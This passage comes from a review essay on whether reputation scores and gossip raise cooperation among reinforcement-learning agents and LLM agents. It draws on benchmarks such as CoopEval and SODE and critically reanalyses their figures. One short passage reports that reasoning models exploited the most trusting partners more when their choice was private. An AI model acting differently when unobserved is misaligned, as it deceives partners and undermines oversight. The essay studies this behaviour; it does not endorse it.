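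Reputation models also usually assume that everyone judges by the same norm. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* points out that standard models impose this shared norm from outside, although experiments find that people's norms differ. In scenario experiments, people did not rate a justified refusal as either good or bad, whereas the stable norms require them to call it good (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020, *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*). LLM agents from different providers might disagree just as much, and an agent that refuses a defector would then lose standing with some partners and keep it with others.

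The biggest obstacle to applying the theory to LLM agents is that they already cooperate without records. In the theory, self-interested strangers in an infinite population never do, so any cooperation that records sustain counts as an increase. The reasoning models mentioned earlier cooperated 60% of the time without reputation cues, probably more because of their training than because of expected payoffs. A score could move such agents closer to full cooperation, or it could give them grounds to refuse partners they would otherwise have helped, and an equilibrium proof can't show which will happen.

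## Simulations of agents that learn by trial and error

Simulations can test whether agents find the equilibria that theory allows. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that were rewarded. In a simple form called Q-learning, an agent estimates the long-run reward for each action in each situation it can recognise. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes acts at random, then moves that action's estimate towards the reward that follows. Defecting in any single encounter of the donation game yields c more than cooperating, so agents learn to defect unless cooperating brings better treatment later often enough to affect their estimates.

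Publishing a score doesn't create that link. Suppose a good score lasts for one further encounter and, compared with a bad score, raises the probability that a partner cooperates by d. Earning a good score is worthwhile if bd > c, so with b = 3 and c = 1, d must exceed one third. Untrained agents act at random, so d is zero. They gain nothing from a good score, so they don't learn to earn one, and they have no reason to give up c to help partners who have one.

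*Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) treats reputation-based cooperation as two coordination problems. Agents have to agree on which conduct earns a good reputation, and they have to agree to act on reputations. According to *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023), the Q-learning agents in the 2021 study failed to cooperate even with a central reputation scheme that theory predicted would work. Cooperation emerged only with the addition of agents with fixed strategies or an "introspective" bonus that rewarded each agent partly according to how its strategy would do against a copy of itself.

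That bonus can produce cooperation without any reputation score. A cooperator earns b − c against its copy and a defector earns nothing, so unconditional cooperation yields more reward than defection once the bonus makes up more than c/b of the reward. This is the same threshold as for assortment, except that the meetings between like agents are imaginary.

Lin and colleagues attribute the difficulty to what they call the influence attribution problem. An agent's action changes its record, which changes how later partners behave, and their behaviour changes other records before the agent receives any resulting reward. In their tests, standard learners came to act the same way towards everyone, even where doing well required telling partners apart. Their own method, which models how others respond to reputations, reached 99% of a full-cooperation benchmark. But it learned in a population that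 already followed fixed norms, including two of the leading eight, so its designers had solved both coordination problems in advance.

### One learner among agents with fixed rules

*Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents COOPER, a method by which agents learn both how to rate partners and how to treat them. Each agent keeps a private rating of every other agent, from −1 to 1, and adjusts it after hearing its neighbours' ratings and after its own encounters. In most of the tests, ten agents played 50 rounds of a donation game, in which an agent can give up 0.3 points so that its partner gains 0.5. Pairings in these tests were random, and all ratings started at zero.

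In one test, a single COOPER learner joined nine agents that defect unless their partner's rating is above 0.5. Without the learner, those nine keep defecting because none of their ratings ever reaches 0.5. The learner cooperated until its rating passed the threshold, and the others then began to cooperate with it. It rated them higher for this, gossip spread those ratings, and they started cooperating with each other as well. The group's average reward was higher than with any of the rival learning methods. Every cooperative act adds b − c to the group's total reward, so total cooperation was higher too.

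This is a real increase in cooperation, but the agents labeled defectors were conditional cooperators that would cooperate with anyone who earned a good rating. Agents that always defect would have defected against the learner whatever its rating. The test shows that one cooperative agent can start a reputation system that everyone else already knows how to use.

Another population included two agents that cooperated with everyone and ignored ratings. The learner cooperated slightly less with them than with the agents that checked its rating. It didn't exploit them fully because the other agents would have found out, so the incentive effect gave these two some protection.

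Song and colleagues also trained groups of only COOPER agents, with no fixed rules to adapt to. The table gives their cooperation rates on networks where a few agents have many more connections than the rest.

| Self-play test | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| 10 agents, ratings start at 0 | 73% |
| 30 agents | 40% |
| 60 agents | 34% |
| 10 agents, ratings start at −1 | 56% |
| 10 agents, ratings start at random | 48% |
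| 10 agents, ratings start at +1 | 38% |
| 10 agents, dishonest gossip allowed | 47% |

Agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, received the same ratings as input and still converged on defection, even when the cost of cooperating was only 0.1. The larger COOPER groups trained for the same number of steps as the small one, so part of their shortfall may be due to unfinished learning. Song and colleagues suspect that gossip also took longer to spread in larger groups.

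Cooperation in these groups also depended on agents' direct experience with each other, not just on shared ratings. Any two agents met about five times per episode, or roughly a 0.8 chance of meeting again, and direct reciprocity needs a chance of only c/b = 0.6. Cooperation dropped significantly when gossip was removed and agents relied on their own experience. When agents had only gossip and could not update ratings from their own encounters, cooperation never emerged.

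On fully connected networks, where everyone hears everyone's gossip, COOPER agents developed a norm very different from those in the theory. An agent lowered its rating of a partner after cooperating with them and raised it after defecting. In the two-player example that Song and colleagues work through, this makes both agents alternate between cooperating and defecting, whatever the other does. They call this pattern an equilibrium, but under their rules an agent that always defected would average a reward of 0.25 per round, against 0.1 for one that kept alternating. The ratings depend on the rater's own last move rather than the partner's behavior, and a smarter learner would exploit them.

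### Paying agents for a good reputation

Many simulations avoid the learning problem by making reputation part of the reward. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) replaces the usual global score with agents' own opinions. Agents form these from what they observe, then average them with the opinions of their neighbours, who keep changing. In each round of the main game, 15 agents split at random into three tables of five, and each agent chooses one action to play against its whole table. The payoffs (3, 2, 1 and 0) are those of a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, plus one point for each player.

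In Wu and Silva's simulations, agents cooperated in about 95% of rounds with reputation, however far gossip travelled, and defected without it. But Wu and Silva add each agent's reputation, which runs from −1 to 1, to its reward. An agent that keeps cooperating ends up near 1, and one that keeps defecting against cooperators ends up near −1. That difference of 2 per round is twice what an agent gains in the game by defecting, so agents could learn to cooperate without looking at a partner's reputation.

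The baseline removes both the reputational information and the bonus, so the experiment can't show how much each contributes. Giving agents the bonus while hiding reputations from partners would separate the two effects, and most of the 95% would probably remain. The bonus formula pools the whole population's opinions even when agents share theirs only locally, which may help explain why it hardly mattered how far gossip spread. Wu and Silva attribute the small effect of gossip's reach to the changing tables, which soon let agents observe nearly everybody for themselves.

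Wu and Silva also tested Harvest, the apple-gathering game in which apples stop growing back where agents pick them all. Agents can use a beam to remove each other from play temporarily. They gathered an average of more than 110 apples each with reputation and about 50 without. This average excludes the bonus and includes agents who were out of play, so the group as a whole gained.

When agents shared opinions with everyone, the total harvest was largest but less equally divided. Wu and Silva suggest that once everybody knows an agent's bad reputation, others may keep removing that agent from play. The inequality would then come from unequal participation, although fewer agents were out of play on average than in the baseline.

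A bonus can also backfire. Song and colleagues tested LR2, an earlier method that multiplies an agent's payoff by a factor that rises with its reputation. When a cooperator's partner defects, the cooperator's loss therefore counts most if its reputation is at its highest. With the standard settings and a cost of 0.3, the loss counts as 0.3 for an agent rated 1 and 0.15 for an agent rated 0.

A platform or developer could reward agents for their reputations in practice, and any extra cooperation would then be a real increase. But these simulations are much weaker evidence that a score would change the behavior of agents that care only about their payoffs.

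### A stable mix of cooperators and defectors

In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) placed 40,000 Q-learning agents on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with the same four neighbours throughout. An agent's payoff is 1 for mutual cooperation, T (between 1 and 2) for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 otherwise. Reputation scores run from 0 to 100. In the runs described here, a low scorer gains 3 points by cooperating and a high scorer loses 3 by defecting, while all other changes are 1 point.

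An agent's score affects its learning in two ways. It supplies a share θ of the reward, which the paper calls concern for reputation, and it determines how often the agent acts at random. At the strongest setting, an agent with a score of 0 whose neighbours all have 100 acts at random 39% of the time, while an agent with a score of 100 whose neighbours all have 0 does so 0.1% of the time. Agents choose based only on their own last action, so they can't treat high and low scorers differently.

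At T = 1.5, most agents defected when θ was 0.1, and nearly all cooperated when it was 0.9. At 0.6, high-scoring cooperators and low-scoring defectors settled into a stable pattern like a checkerboard. Li and colleagues explain this by comparing an agent's immediate rewards for cooperating and defecting. Cooperating is better if the number of cooperating neighbours is below

$$n^* = \frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\cdot\frac{16\,T}{100\,(T-1)}$$

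At θ = 0.6 the threshold is 0.72, so an agent does better to cooperate only when none of its neighbours do. At θ = 0.9 it is 4.32, and an agent has only four neighbours, so cooperating is always better. Cooperating becomes the better choice in every case at about θ = 0.89, where reputation makes up nearly nine-tenths of the reward.

Total cooperation rises in the checkerboard, so it is not reallocation in the sense defined earlier. Every agent has the same four partners at every level of concern, so a higher cooperation rate means more cooperative acts. About 97% of cooperators' neighbours were defecting, the opposite of assortative matching.

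Nearly all the benefit of the extra cooperation goes to defectors. In a perfect checkerboard with T = 1.5, a cooperator earns nothing from the game and a defector earns 6. The cooperator keeps cooperating because a top score adds 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 to its reward, while the defector's game payoff adds only 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. The mean game payoff is 3, compared with 2.5 if the same number of cooperators were scattered at random and 4 if everyone cooperated. Mixing cooperators with defectors raises the mean payoff here because R + P − S − T is negative, and sorting lowers the mean payoff when that is true.

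Li and colleagues put the cooperation rate in this state at about 60% and attribute the excess over 50% largely to low scorers trying out cooperation. However, their figures for which agents neighbour each other imply a rate of about 50%, because the number of links between cooperators and defectors must be the same whether counted from the cooperators' side or the defectors' side.

The pattern also depends on the game's unusual payoffs, which give an agent surrounded by defectors 0 whether it cooperates or defects. In the donation game, a cooperator gives up c whatever its neighbours do. The number of cooperating neighbours would therefore not affect the difference in payoff between cooperating and defecting, and this explanation for a stable mix would no longer work.

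Li and colleagues also ran the model with θ = 0, so that a good score earned no reward. Cooperation still rose when they made low scorers act at random more often, and it fell when they did the same to high scorers. This is their best evidence that reputation can matter without a bonus, although the model's designers still wrote the rule linking scores to random action. Part of the gain may come from the randomness itself, because an agent acting at random cooperates half the time, far more often than one that has learned to defect.

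### An abrupt switch

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergence of cooperation* a sudden change from full cooperation to full defection as the temptation to defect increased. Their agents also played with four fixed neighbours, but in a donation game where a cooperator loses t and gives its partner 1 + t, so a larger t means a stronger temptation to defect. Populations could reach full cooperation when t was 0.42 or lower. Near 0.47, some runs ended with about 80% cooperation and others with none, depending on their random starting conditions. At higher values, everyone defected.

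Reputation in this model determines how much agents care about their neighbours' payoffs. If r is the average reputation in the neighbourhood, from 0 to 1, an agent's reward is 1 − r times its own payoff plus r times its neighbours' average payoff. Zhao and colleagues calculate that cooperating raises an agent's immediate reward when

$$r > \frac{4t}{1+5t}$$

which is 0.56 at t = 0.47. Cooperation improves local reputations, and better reputations strengthen the incentive to cooperate, so the population tends to tip all the way in one direction. In the checkerboard model cooperating became more costly as more neighbours cooperated, and this kept the two types in balance.

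Zhao and colleagues argue that reputation promotes cooperation in their model without directly rewarding it. That claim seems too strong, because an agent rewarded for its neighbours' payoffs is rewarded for helping them. By their formula, agents that always gave their neighbours' payoffs a weight of one half would favour cooperation at any temptation below one third, even without reputations. Turning off reputation in the model also removes the weight on neighbours' payoffs, so comparing results with and without reputation doesn't isolate the effect of the reputation score.

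The result still matters for testing reputation systems because, near the switch, cooperation could collapse almost completely and then recover after about 100,000 steps. A shorter test would have recorded a failure, and a single run at t = 0.47 could have shown either outcome.

### Learners that change partners

Agents learn to use reputation scores much more easily when they can choose their partners. Under random matching, an agent that cooperates in response to a good score gives up c and has to wait for any return. An agent that picks a well-rated partner may receive b immediately, so acting on scores is in its own interest whether or not other agents do the same.

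Dasgupta and Musolesi describe an earlier study in which agents trained with deep Q-learning chose partners based on each potential partner's most recent action. The agents learned to prefer cooperators, and cooperation emerged. The study did not examine whether an agent could cooperate once to attract a partner and then exploit it. Dasgupta and Musolesi's own simulations add punishment to partner choice and reputation. Cooperation was highest when both partners and third parties punished, but total reward was significantly higher when only partners did.

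Matching by merit can go wrong when an agent's score reflects its group rather than the agent itself. *A Bad Barrel Spoils a Good Apple* (2022) simulates cooperative and selfish agents in groups that periodically take new members. Agents cooperate if enough of their group mates recently did, and they adjust this threshold based on their results. They receive no reward for reputation itself. A cooperative agent placed in a bad group learns to defect to avoid exploitation. It then looks like a selfish agent, so good groups won't admit it.

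This differs from an ordinary scoring error because the agent's behavior comes to match its bad score. If 10 of the 50 cooperative agents in the 100-agent example ended up in bad groups and their cooperation rate dropped from 0.9 to 0.1, the population would lose 8 of its 50 cooperative acts per round. More data on those ten agents in their groups would only confirm the low scores.

Cooperation arose more easily in an earlier model by Nax and colleagues. It emerged even with a 1% chance that matching used individual rather than group merit, but the agents all started out equally cooperative.

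In *A Bad Barrel Spoils a Good Apple*, stranded agents could recover through one-to-one interactions outside their group, where each partner can see who cooperated. This worked best when the network mostly linked similar agents, because a stranded cooperator then had cooperative contacts who responded in kind and could bring it into a better group. But its departure left the selfish agents with fewer cooperative partners to learn from. Total cooperation therefore rises only if the agents that recover add more cooperative acts than the selfish agents would have performed had they stayed in contact.

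## Language-model experiments: fixed partners against changing partners

The agents in these simulations had to discover by trial and error that cooperating could benefit them. An LLM agent has already been trained on text about the prisoner's dilemma and can play a new game from a written description. An experimenter can therefore switch the same model from a fixed partner to a series of strangers by changing a few paragraphs of its prompt. The benchmark *CoopEval* does this with four games.

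### Six models and four games

The six competitors were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The prompt told each model to maximise its own total points and to give a probability for each action. The actions had neutral codes such as A0 and A1.

The prisoner's dilemma in the benchmark is a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, with one point added to each player's payoff. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to put one unit into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower number, and if the numbers differ, the player who named the higher one also gives the other 2 points. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to give a partner an extra 4 dollars. The partner quadruples whatever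 it holds and decides whether to share it.

With no mechanism, the models played each game once. In the repetition condition, they kept the same partners, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the prompt listed the last three rounds. The reputation condition used the same 80% chance, but each agent met randomly drawn partners every round and saw what those partners had done in their last three rounds. A fuller version also showed the histories of the partners' earlier partners.

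*CoopEval* reports payoffs on the scale used earlier, from 0 for universal defection to 1 for full cooperation. The rows below for individual games show the published payoffs converted to that scale.

| Game | No mechanism | Repetition | Reputation, partner's history | Reputation, earlier partners' histories added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
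| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Mean of the four | 0.072 | 0.587 | 0.321 | 0.227 |

For comparison, agents scored 0.695 when they could delegate their moves to a mediator and 0.801 when they could sign contracts that attached payments to actions.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, every cooperative act adds the same amount to the group's payoff, so the score equals the cooperation rate. In the traveler's dilemma, though, the players' combined payoff is twice the lower number, so an agent that names 5 adds nothing if its partner names 2. In the trust game, the combined payoff depends only on the investor, so a score of 0.67 means that investors handed over the extra money two-thirds of the time. It doesn't show how often their partners shared.

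Reputation raised the score substantially in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, slightly in the public goods game and not at all in the traveler's dilemma, where the models had the most trouble. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under each mechanism in all four games, including the traveler's dilemma, given long enough histories and a high enough chance of another round. They were surprised that mechanisms with the same theoretical guarantee performed so differently.

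### The missing condition

Matching was random and the number of rounds was fixed in advance, so neither sorting nor a change in participation can explain the rise from 0.072 to 0.321. The groups earned more, and in the prisoner's dilemma they performed more cooperative acts per round. Total cooperation therefore increased, but it is unclear how much of the increase came from the record itself.

Without a mechanism, agents played only once. Under reputation, they expected more rounds, could see their partners' past actions, and knew that later partners would see theirs. The prompt also told them that an agent's action "may influence their decisions", meaning those of later partners. *CoopEval* has no condition that rematches agents over many rounds without a record, so it can't show how much of the rise in score from 0.07 to 0.32 came from the record. A low score in such a condition seems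 more likely, since the models nearly always defected in single games, and it would mean that the record produced most of the gain, but this wasn't tested.

The same gap makes it hard to explain why repetition beat reputation. Both conditions used the same models, payoffs, chance of another round and number of rounds shown, so none of these can explain the difference. But at least three other things changed together: under reputation, an agent had a new partner every round, judged that partner by how it had treated others, and mixed with the whole population.

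The last of these could matter a lot. A model that always defects spoils only its own partnership in a fixed pair, but in a mixed pool it meets everyone, and agents that retaliate end up with defections on their own records. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few uncooperative agents could reduce cooperation throughout the pool. Testing populations made up of copies of one model would show how much of the gap comes from mixing models. A many-round condition with rematching but no records would show how much of the cooperation lost through rematching is restored by records. The separating design described earlier would also distinguish the effect of being recorded from the effect of seeing a record.

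Confusion over the prompts already looks like a weak explanation. Reputation prompts are longer and more complicated, especially when they nest one agent's history inside another's, but the models still handled changing partners well in the benchmark's stag hunt. In that game, cooperating is an agent's best choice as long as its partner cooperates, so the models had no temptation to defect. Of a possible 5 points for full cooperation, they earned 4.96 with their partners' histories, 4.89 with the fuller histories and 4.79 under repetition.

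### How the models used the records

As noted earlier, these models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, but the partners' histories may not explain the difference. An agent has no history only in its first round, so cooperation that declined over time for any other reason would produce the same pattern.

Under the benchmark's settings, even fairly mild discrimination between good and bad records would have made cooperation profitable. A cooperative act cost 1 point and stayed visible for three rounds. Allowing for the chance that the game ended, an agent could expect to meet about 1.95 partners who would see it. The earlier test of whether a good score is worthwhile, bd > c, becomes 2 × 1.95 × d > 1, so a good record had to raise each partner's chance of cooperating by only about 26 percentage points.

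Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons that models gave for their choices. The models often cited uncertainty about other players' intentions. When they cooperated, their most common reasons were their own payoff and the search for an equilibrium strategy, so they often understood why a selfish agent might cooperate. Doubts about the other players may have stopped them from cooperating in other cases. However, a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its choice.

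The benchmark also varied how many rounds the prompt showed and how likely another round was, in the prisoner's dilemma only. Converted to cooperation rates, the results were:

| Rounds shown | Chance of another round | Repetition | Reputation, partner's history | Reputation, earlier partners' histories added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 85% | 49% | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | 86% | 54% | 47% |
| 3 | 80% | 77% | 41% | 36% |
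| 3 | 90% | 84% | 32% | 41% |
| 4 | 80% | 85% | 42% | 41% |

Under both kinds of reputation, agents cooperated more with two rounds of history than with three or four. This is consistent with the idea that longer records give agents more reasons to withhold cooperation. But four rounds did no worse than three, and cooperation under repetition also dipped at three. The main experiments used three rounds and an 80% chance, which happened to be the worst setting for repetition and close to the worst for reputation.

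The advantage of repetition looks much more solid. Its lowest rate in the table, 77%, is well above the highest rate under reputation, 54%.

A higher chance of another round should make cooperation more attractive, because an agent has more future partners to impress. But when agents saw their partner's history, cooperation fell from 54% to 41% to 32% as the chance rose. The scoring method may be partly responsible. *CoopEval* weights each round by the chance that the game would last that long, so at 80% the first round contributes about a fifth of the score and the first three contribute about half. At 90%, later rounds count for more. If cooperation declines as records accumulate, this weighting would lower the score as the chance rises, and a marketplace that ran for thousands of rounds could do worse than any figure in the table. That explanation is only a possibility, because the fuller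 histories didn't show the same steady decline.

Adding the earlier partners' histories lowered the overall score from 0.321 to 0.227. In theory, this information should help agents excuse justified defections, and the theorem's proof uses it to track who is in good standing. But the strategy in the proof needs an unlimited history, and three rounds may be too few to work out who started a chain of defections. Agents could then see many defections but be able to excuse only a few.

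### Selection by payoff

In a separate analysis, *CoopEval* simulates users switching to whichever models earn the most. The population starts with equal shares of the six models, and the better earners gain share over 1,000 steps. Each model behaves toward the others as it did in the experiments, so any change in the average comes from the changing mix of models.

Without a mechanism, selection eliminated most of what little cooperation there was. Under repetition, selection raised the score from 0.587 to 0.992. The change was most striking in the public goods game, where the cooperation rate rose from 33% to over 99%. This happened because the population filled up with models that cooperated with each other, not because any model learned. Changing which models took part mattered more than whether the mechanism was repetition or reputation.

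Tewolde and colleagues did not run selection under reputation because the method needs a table of what each model earns against each combination of partners, and under reputation a model's earnings depend on every model in the population. Their general conclusion that selection strengthens cooperation mechanisms is therefore based only on repetition, mediation and contracts.

The payoffs under reputation give some reason for doubt. A player in the public goods game can guarantee itself at least 1 point by defecting, but Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning averaged 0.947 points when agents saw the fuller histories, so it must sometimes have contributed when nobody else did. Selection would initially have reduced its share of the population, and so some of the group's contributions. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o earned the least of any model when there was no mechanism and the most under reputation,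 so selection would at first have favoured the model it eliminated before. A proper test would rerun the whole population each time its composition changed.

### Small models with a changing partner

Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, come closer to testing the condition that *CoopEval* lacks. They tested five small open models over 100 rounds and compared them with people in a 2022 experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues. The payoffs are those of a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus one point per round for each player.

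People cooperated 56.1% of the time with fixed partners and 28.5% with shuffled ones. Most of the models showed no such drop. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both conditions, and Falcon stayed above 87% in both. Gemma fell from 93% to 88%. Llama 3.1 and Phi cooperated more with shuffled partners, with Phi rising from 28% to 50%.

In the shuffled condition, the model was told that its opponent would change from round to round and was given no history of that opponent, but it played a single agent with no memory throughout. The comparison therefore changes three things: what the model is told about its partner, the history it sees, and whether its partner can respond to what it does. Each model appears to have played only one run of 100 rounds per condition, and Gao and Raffo report no significance tests.

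Over 100 rounds, an agent earns 100 points, plus 3 for each time its partner cooperates, minus 1 for each time it cooperates itself. Phi's 248 points in the shuffled condition therefore imply that its memoryless opponent cooperated 66 times. If that opponent was another copy of Phi, as the set-up suggests, the model cooperated 66% of the time with no memory and 50% when it expected changing partners. With the full history of one partner, Phi cooperated only 28% of the time, and its 177 points imply that its partner cooperated 35% of the time. One run can't establish a trend, but this pattern is consistent with *CoopEval*'s finding that models treated strangers without a history comparatively well.

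### Why the two studies disagree

In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, all six models earned more with fixed partners than under reputation, whereas most of Gao and Raffo's models showed no difference or did better when partners changed. The payoffs probably explain little of this contrast. Defecting gains an agent 1 point per round in both studies. Cooperating gives the partner 3 points in one study and 2 in the other, but a purely selfish agent would ignore the partner's gain in a single round.

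Differences between the models are a better explanation. The small models are older and answered without reasoning at length. GPT-4o, the oldest model in *CoopEval*, also cooperated about half the time in most single games, and it had the smallest gap between repetition and reputation in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents that cooperate out of habit have less to gain from a lasting partnership because they don't need the threat of retaliation. Reasoning alone can't explain the difference, because Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning defected in single games and had the largest gap.

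The prompts also differ. *CoopEval* asked most of its models to think step by step and then give probabilities. Gao and Raffo told theirs to act as human decision-makers with limited ability to compute strategies, and to answer with a single letter, B for blue or Y for yellow. Blue always meant cooperation and came first in the prompt, so a model that answers B 100 times in a row may be cooperating or may be biased toward the first option. Swapping the colours would be an easy way to find out which.

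On reputation, the results differ mainly in how much the models cooperate before anyone adds a record. Qwen 2.5 cooperated with supposedly changing partners in every round, so a score could only have lowered its total. The newer models in *CoopEval* cooperated very little without a score, so adding one could raise their total a great deal.

### How far wording moves cooperation

The difference in prompts could easily matter. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had pairs of identical models play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and changed only how the prompt presented the agent's personality. Every version described a strategic agent that wanted to maximise its payoff. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when the description was a plain paragraph and 23.0% when it was a descriptive bullet list, with each figure averaged over 30 runs.

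That is a change of 75 percentage points, about twice the gap between repetition and reputation in *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma. Ye and colleagues made similar changes with three other models, and varied how the prompt described the game and laid out the history. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation from each kind of change.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
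|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the personality | 75.2 points | 77.7 points | 36.0 points | 7.7 points |
| Description of the game | 19.3 points | 3.3 points | 9.0 points | 8.8 points |
| Layout of the history | 6.2 points | 2.7 points | 13.8 points | 1.0 point |

Gemini's two figures below the top row are not statistically significant, nor are the history figures for Claude and DeepSeek. The small effects in the bottom row suggest that *CoopEval*'s reputation results don't depend much on whether the prompt presents a history as a table or a story. But Ye and colleagues tested only the history of a single partner, which is easier to follow than the records of several strangers.

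*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that describing the game in moral terms made GPT-5.2 more cooperative. If a platform introduces its reputation system with a few words about trust and fairness, cooperation might therefore rise because of those words rather than the scores. To rule this out, an experiment would need to give the group without scores the same introduction.

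Interaction between models can magnify the effect of prompt wording. Against opponents that followed fixed rules, rewriting GPT-5.2's personality description from a paragraph to a list changed its cooperation by an average of 27 points. Against a copy of itself with the same prompt, the change was 75 points, probably because each agent was also responding to the other's changed behaviour. Ye and colleagues found that playing against a copy also magnified the effect in Claude and Gemini, but slightly reduced it in DeepSeek. Testing how a model treats a scripted partner with a good or bad score could therefore give a misleading estimate of the score's effect in a whole population.

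This sensitivity may also explain why reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time without reputation cues in *SODE* but hardly at all in *CoopEval*'s single games. Neither figure is a natural baseline for LLM agents. Ye and colleagues argue that researchers who claim to have found a pattern's cause should check that it holds across several models and under reasonable changes in design and wording. By that standard, *CoopEval* does well on its range of models and games but less well on wording, because it used one standard prompt format throughout.

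Comparing cooperation rates between conditions is safer than relying on the rate in either one, because wording that raises cooperation under both repetition and reputation can leave the difference between them intact. The difference can't stay intact when rates are near 0% or 100%. Adding a score could have raised the cooperation rate of GPT-5.2 agents by at most 2 percentage points when they were described in a paragraph, but by up to 77 when they were described in a list.

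## Language-model experiments: scores and gossip among strangers

If an experimenter assigns every partner and fixes the number of encounters, a reputation score can't sort agents or leave any idle. A change in total cooperation must then come from the incentive effect, the conditioning effect or, over generations, a change in the mix of agents. With one possible exception, the experiments in this section assign partners, so a higher cooperation rate means more cooperative acts.

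### Showing a stranger's score

In *SODE*, a model plays one round of a prisoner's dilemma against a stranger. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The prompt shows the stranger's recent actions and a score from −5 to +5, which adds 1 for each cooperative act and subtracts 1 for each defection. The benchmark has 1,000 trials spread evenly over the eleven possible scores, plus ten control trials with no score.

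Three small reasoning models (versions of Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Olmo 3) cooperated 60% of the time without scores. With scores, they cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high scorers (+3 to +5) than with low scorers (−5 to −3). *SODE* plots the rate at each score without giving the numbers, but since no rate can exceed 100%, the gap means that low scorers received cooperation at most 47% of the time, at least 13 points less than without scores. High scorers received it between 53% and 100% of the time, so they may or may not have gained. The two rates would average 60% only if they were about 87% and 33%.

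The two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, cooperated only 20% of the time without scores. With scores, their cooperation rate was 37 points higher toward high scorers than toward low scorers, so they must have cooperated with high scorers at least 37% of the time, 17 points above the control. Cooperation with low scorers could not fall far below 20%, so if scores were evenly spread, these models probably cooperated more with scores than without.

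A real population wouldn't have an even spread of scores, though. Suppose every agent's score covers its last five actions and all agents have been cooperating at the control rate. Then 34% of the reasoning agents would have high scores and 9% would have low ones. Among the instruction-tuned agents, fewer than 1% would have high scores and 74% would have low ones, so hardly any would benefit from the extra cooperation with high scorers. If agents cooperate with middling scorers at a rate halfway between their rates for high and low scorers, showing scores would at first raise total cooperation among reasoning models only if they cooperated with low scorers more than 27% of the time. For instruction-tuned models, the threshold is 15%. The published gaps are consistent with rates above or below the threshold for both kinds of model.

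The control rates are also uncertain. The ten control trials repeat a single prompt, so if each reasoning model answered them once, the 60% comes from 30 answers and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The benchmark is good evidence that scores redirect cooperation, but it has too few control trials to be more than weak evidence about their effect on total cooperation.

### Telling a model that its choice will go on record

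In half of the trials, the prompt included a notice that future opponents would see the model's choice, and that cooperating would add a point to its score and defecting would subtract one. In the other half, the prompt described the choice as anonymous. The notice raised cooperation by 11.6 percentage points among the reasoning models and by 3.9 among the instruction-tuned ones. If the 1,000 trials are the total for each family of models, a difference of about 6 points could arise by chance, so only the 11.6-point increase is clear evidence of an incentive effect. At some scores, the instruction-tuned models cooperated more when the choice was anonymous.

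When their choice was private, reasoning models sometimes defected more against a stranger with a score of +5 than against one with +4. They seem to take advantage of the most trusting partners when nobody will find out, but the difference is small and comes from a few trials.

The game ended after one round, so no future opponent saw the record. The comparison therefore measures how models respond to a notice, and agents that gained or lost from their records might respond more strongly. The public notice also describes image scoring, which gives agents a reason to cooperate even with known defectors. Engelmann and Fischbacher's human subjects, who did meet later partners, helped 37 percentage points more often when their scores were public.

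The models may also have responded weakly because they didn't think about later rounds. In *SODE*'s 30-round games against opponents with fixed rules, Qwen3 often worked out the expected payoff of the current round alone and defected. With an added reminder that the best choice for one round may not produce the highest total, the gap between its cooperation with generous and with exploitative opponents grew from 53 to 80 points.

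### Gossip among agents told to think ahead

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* studies agents explicitly instructed to maximise their own long-term payoff. The agents build reputations through a framework called ALIGN. After each donation decision, the recipient picks one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a short message about the donor. The message goes into a permanent log that every agent can read. Before deciding whether to donate, an agent also reviews its own experience and writes a brief reflection on what would serve its interests.

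In the main test, nine copies of the same model played a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. Each of the 36 possible pairs met once, with one agent as donor, so direct reciprocity was impossible. Each agent alternated between donating and receiving, and donated four times. The prompt described the game as continuing indefinitely, although it stopped after 36 rounds. A separate test announced the last round in advance. The comparison agents had the same instructions and memory but no gossip. The cooperation rates below are averages over five runs.

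| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini, chat | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, chat | 8% | 60% | 0% |
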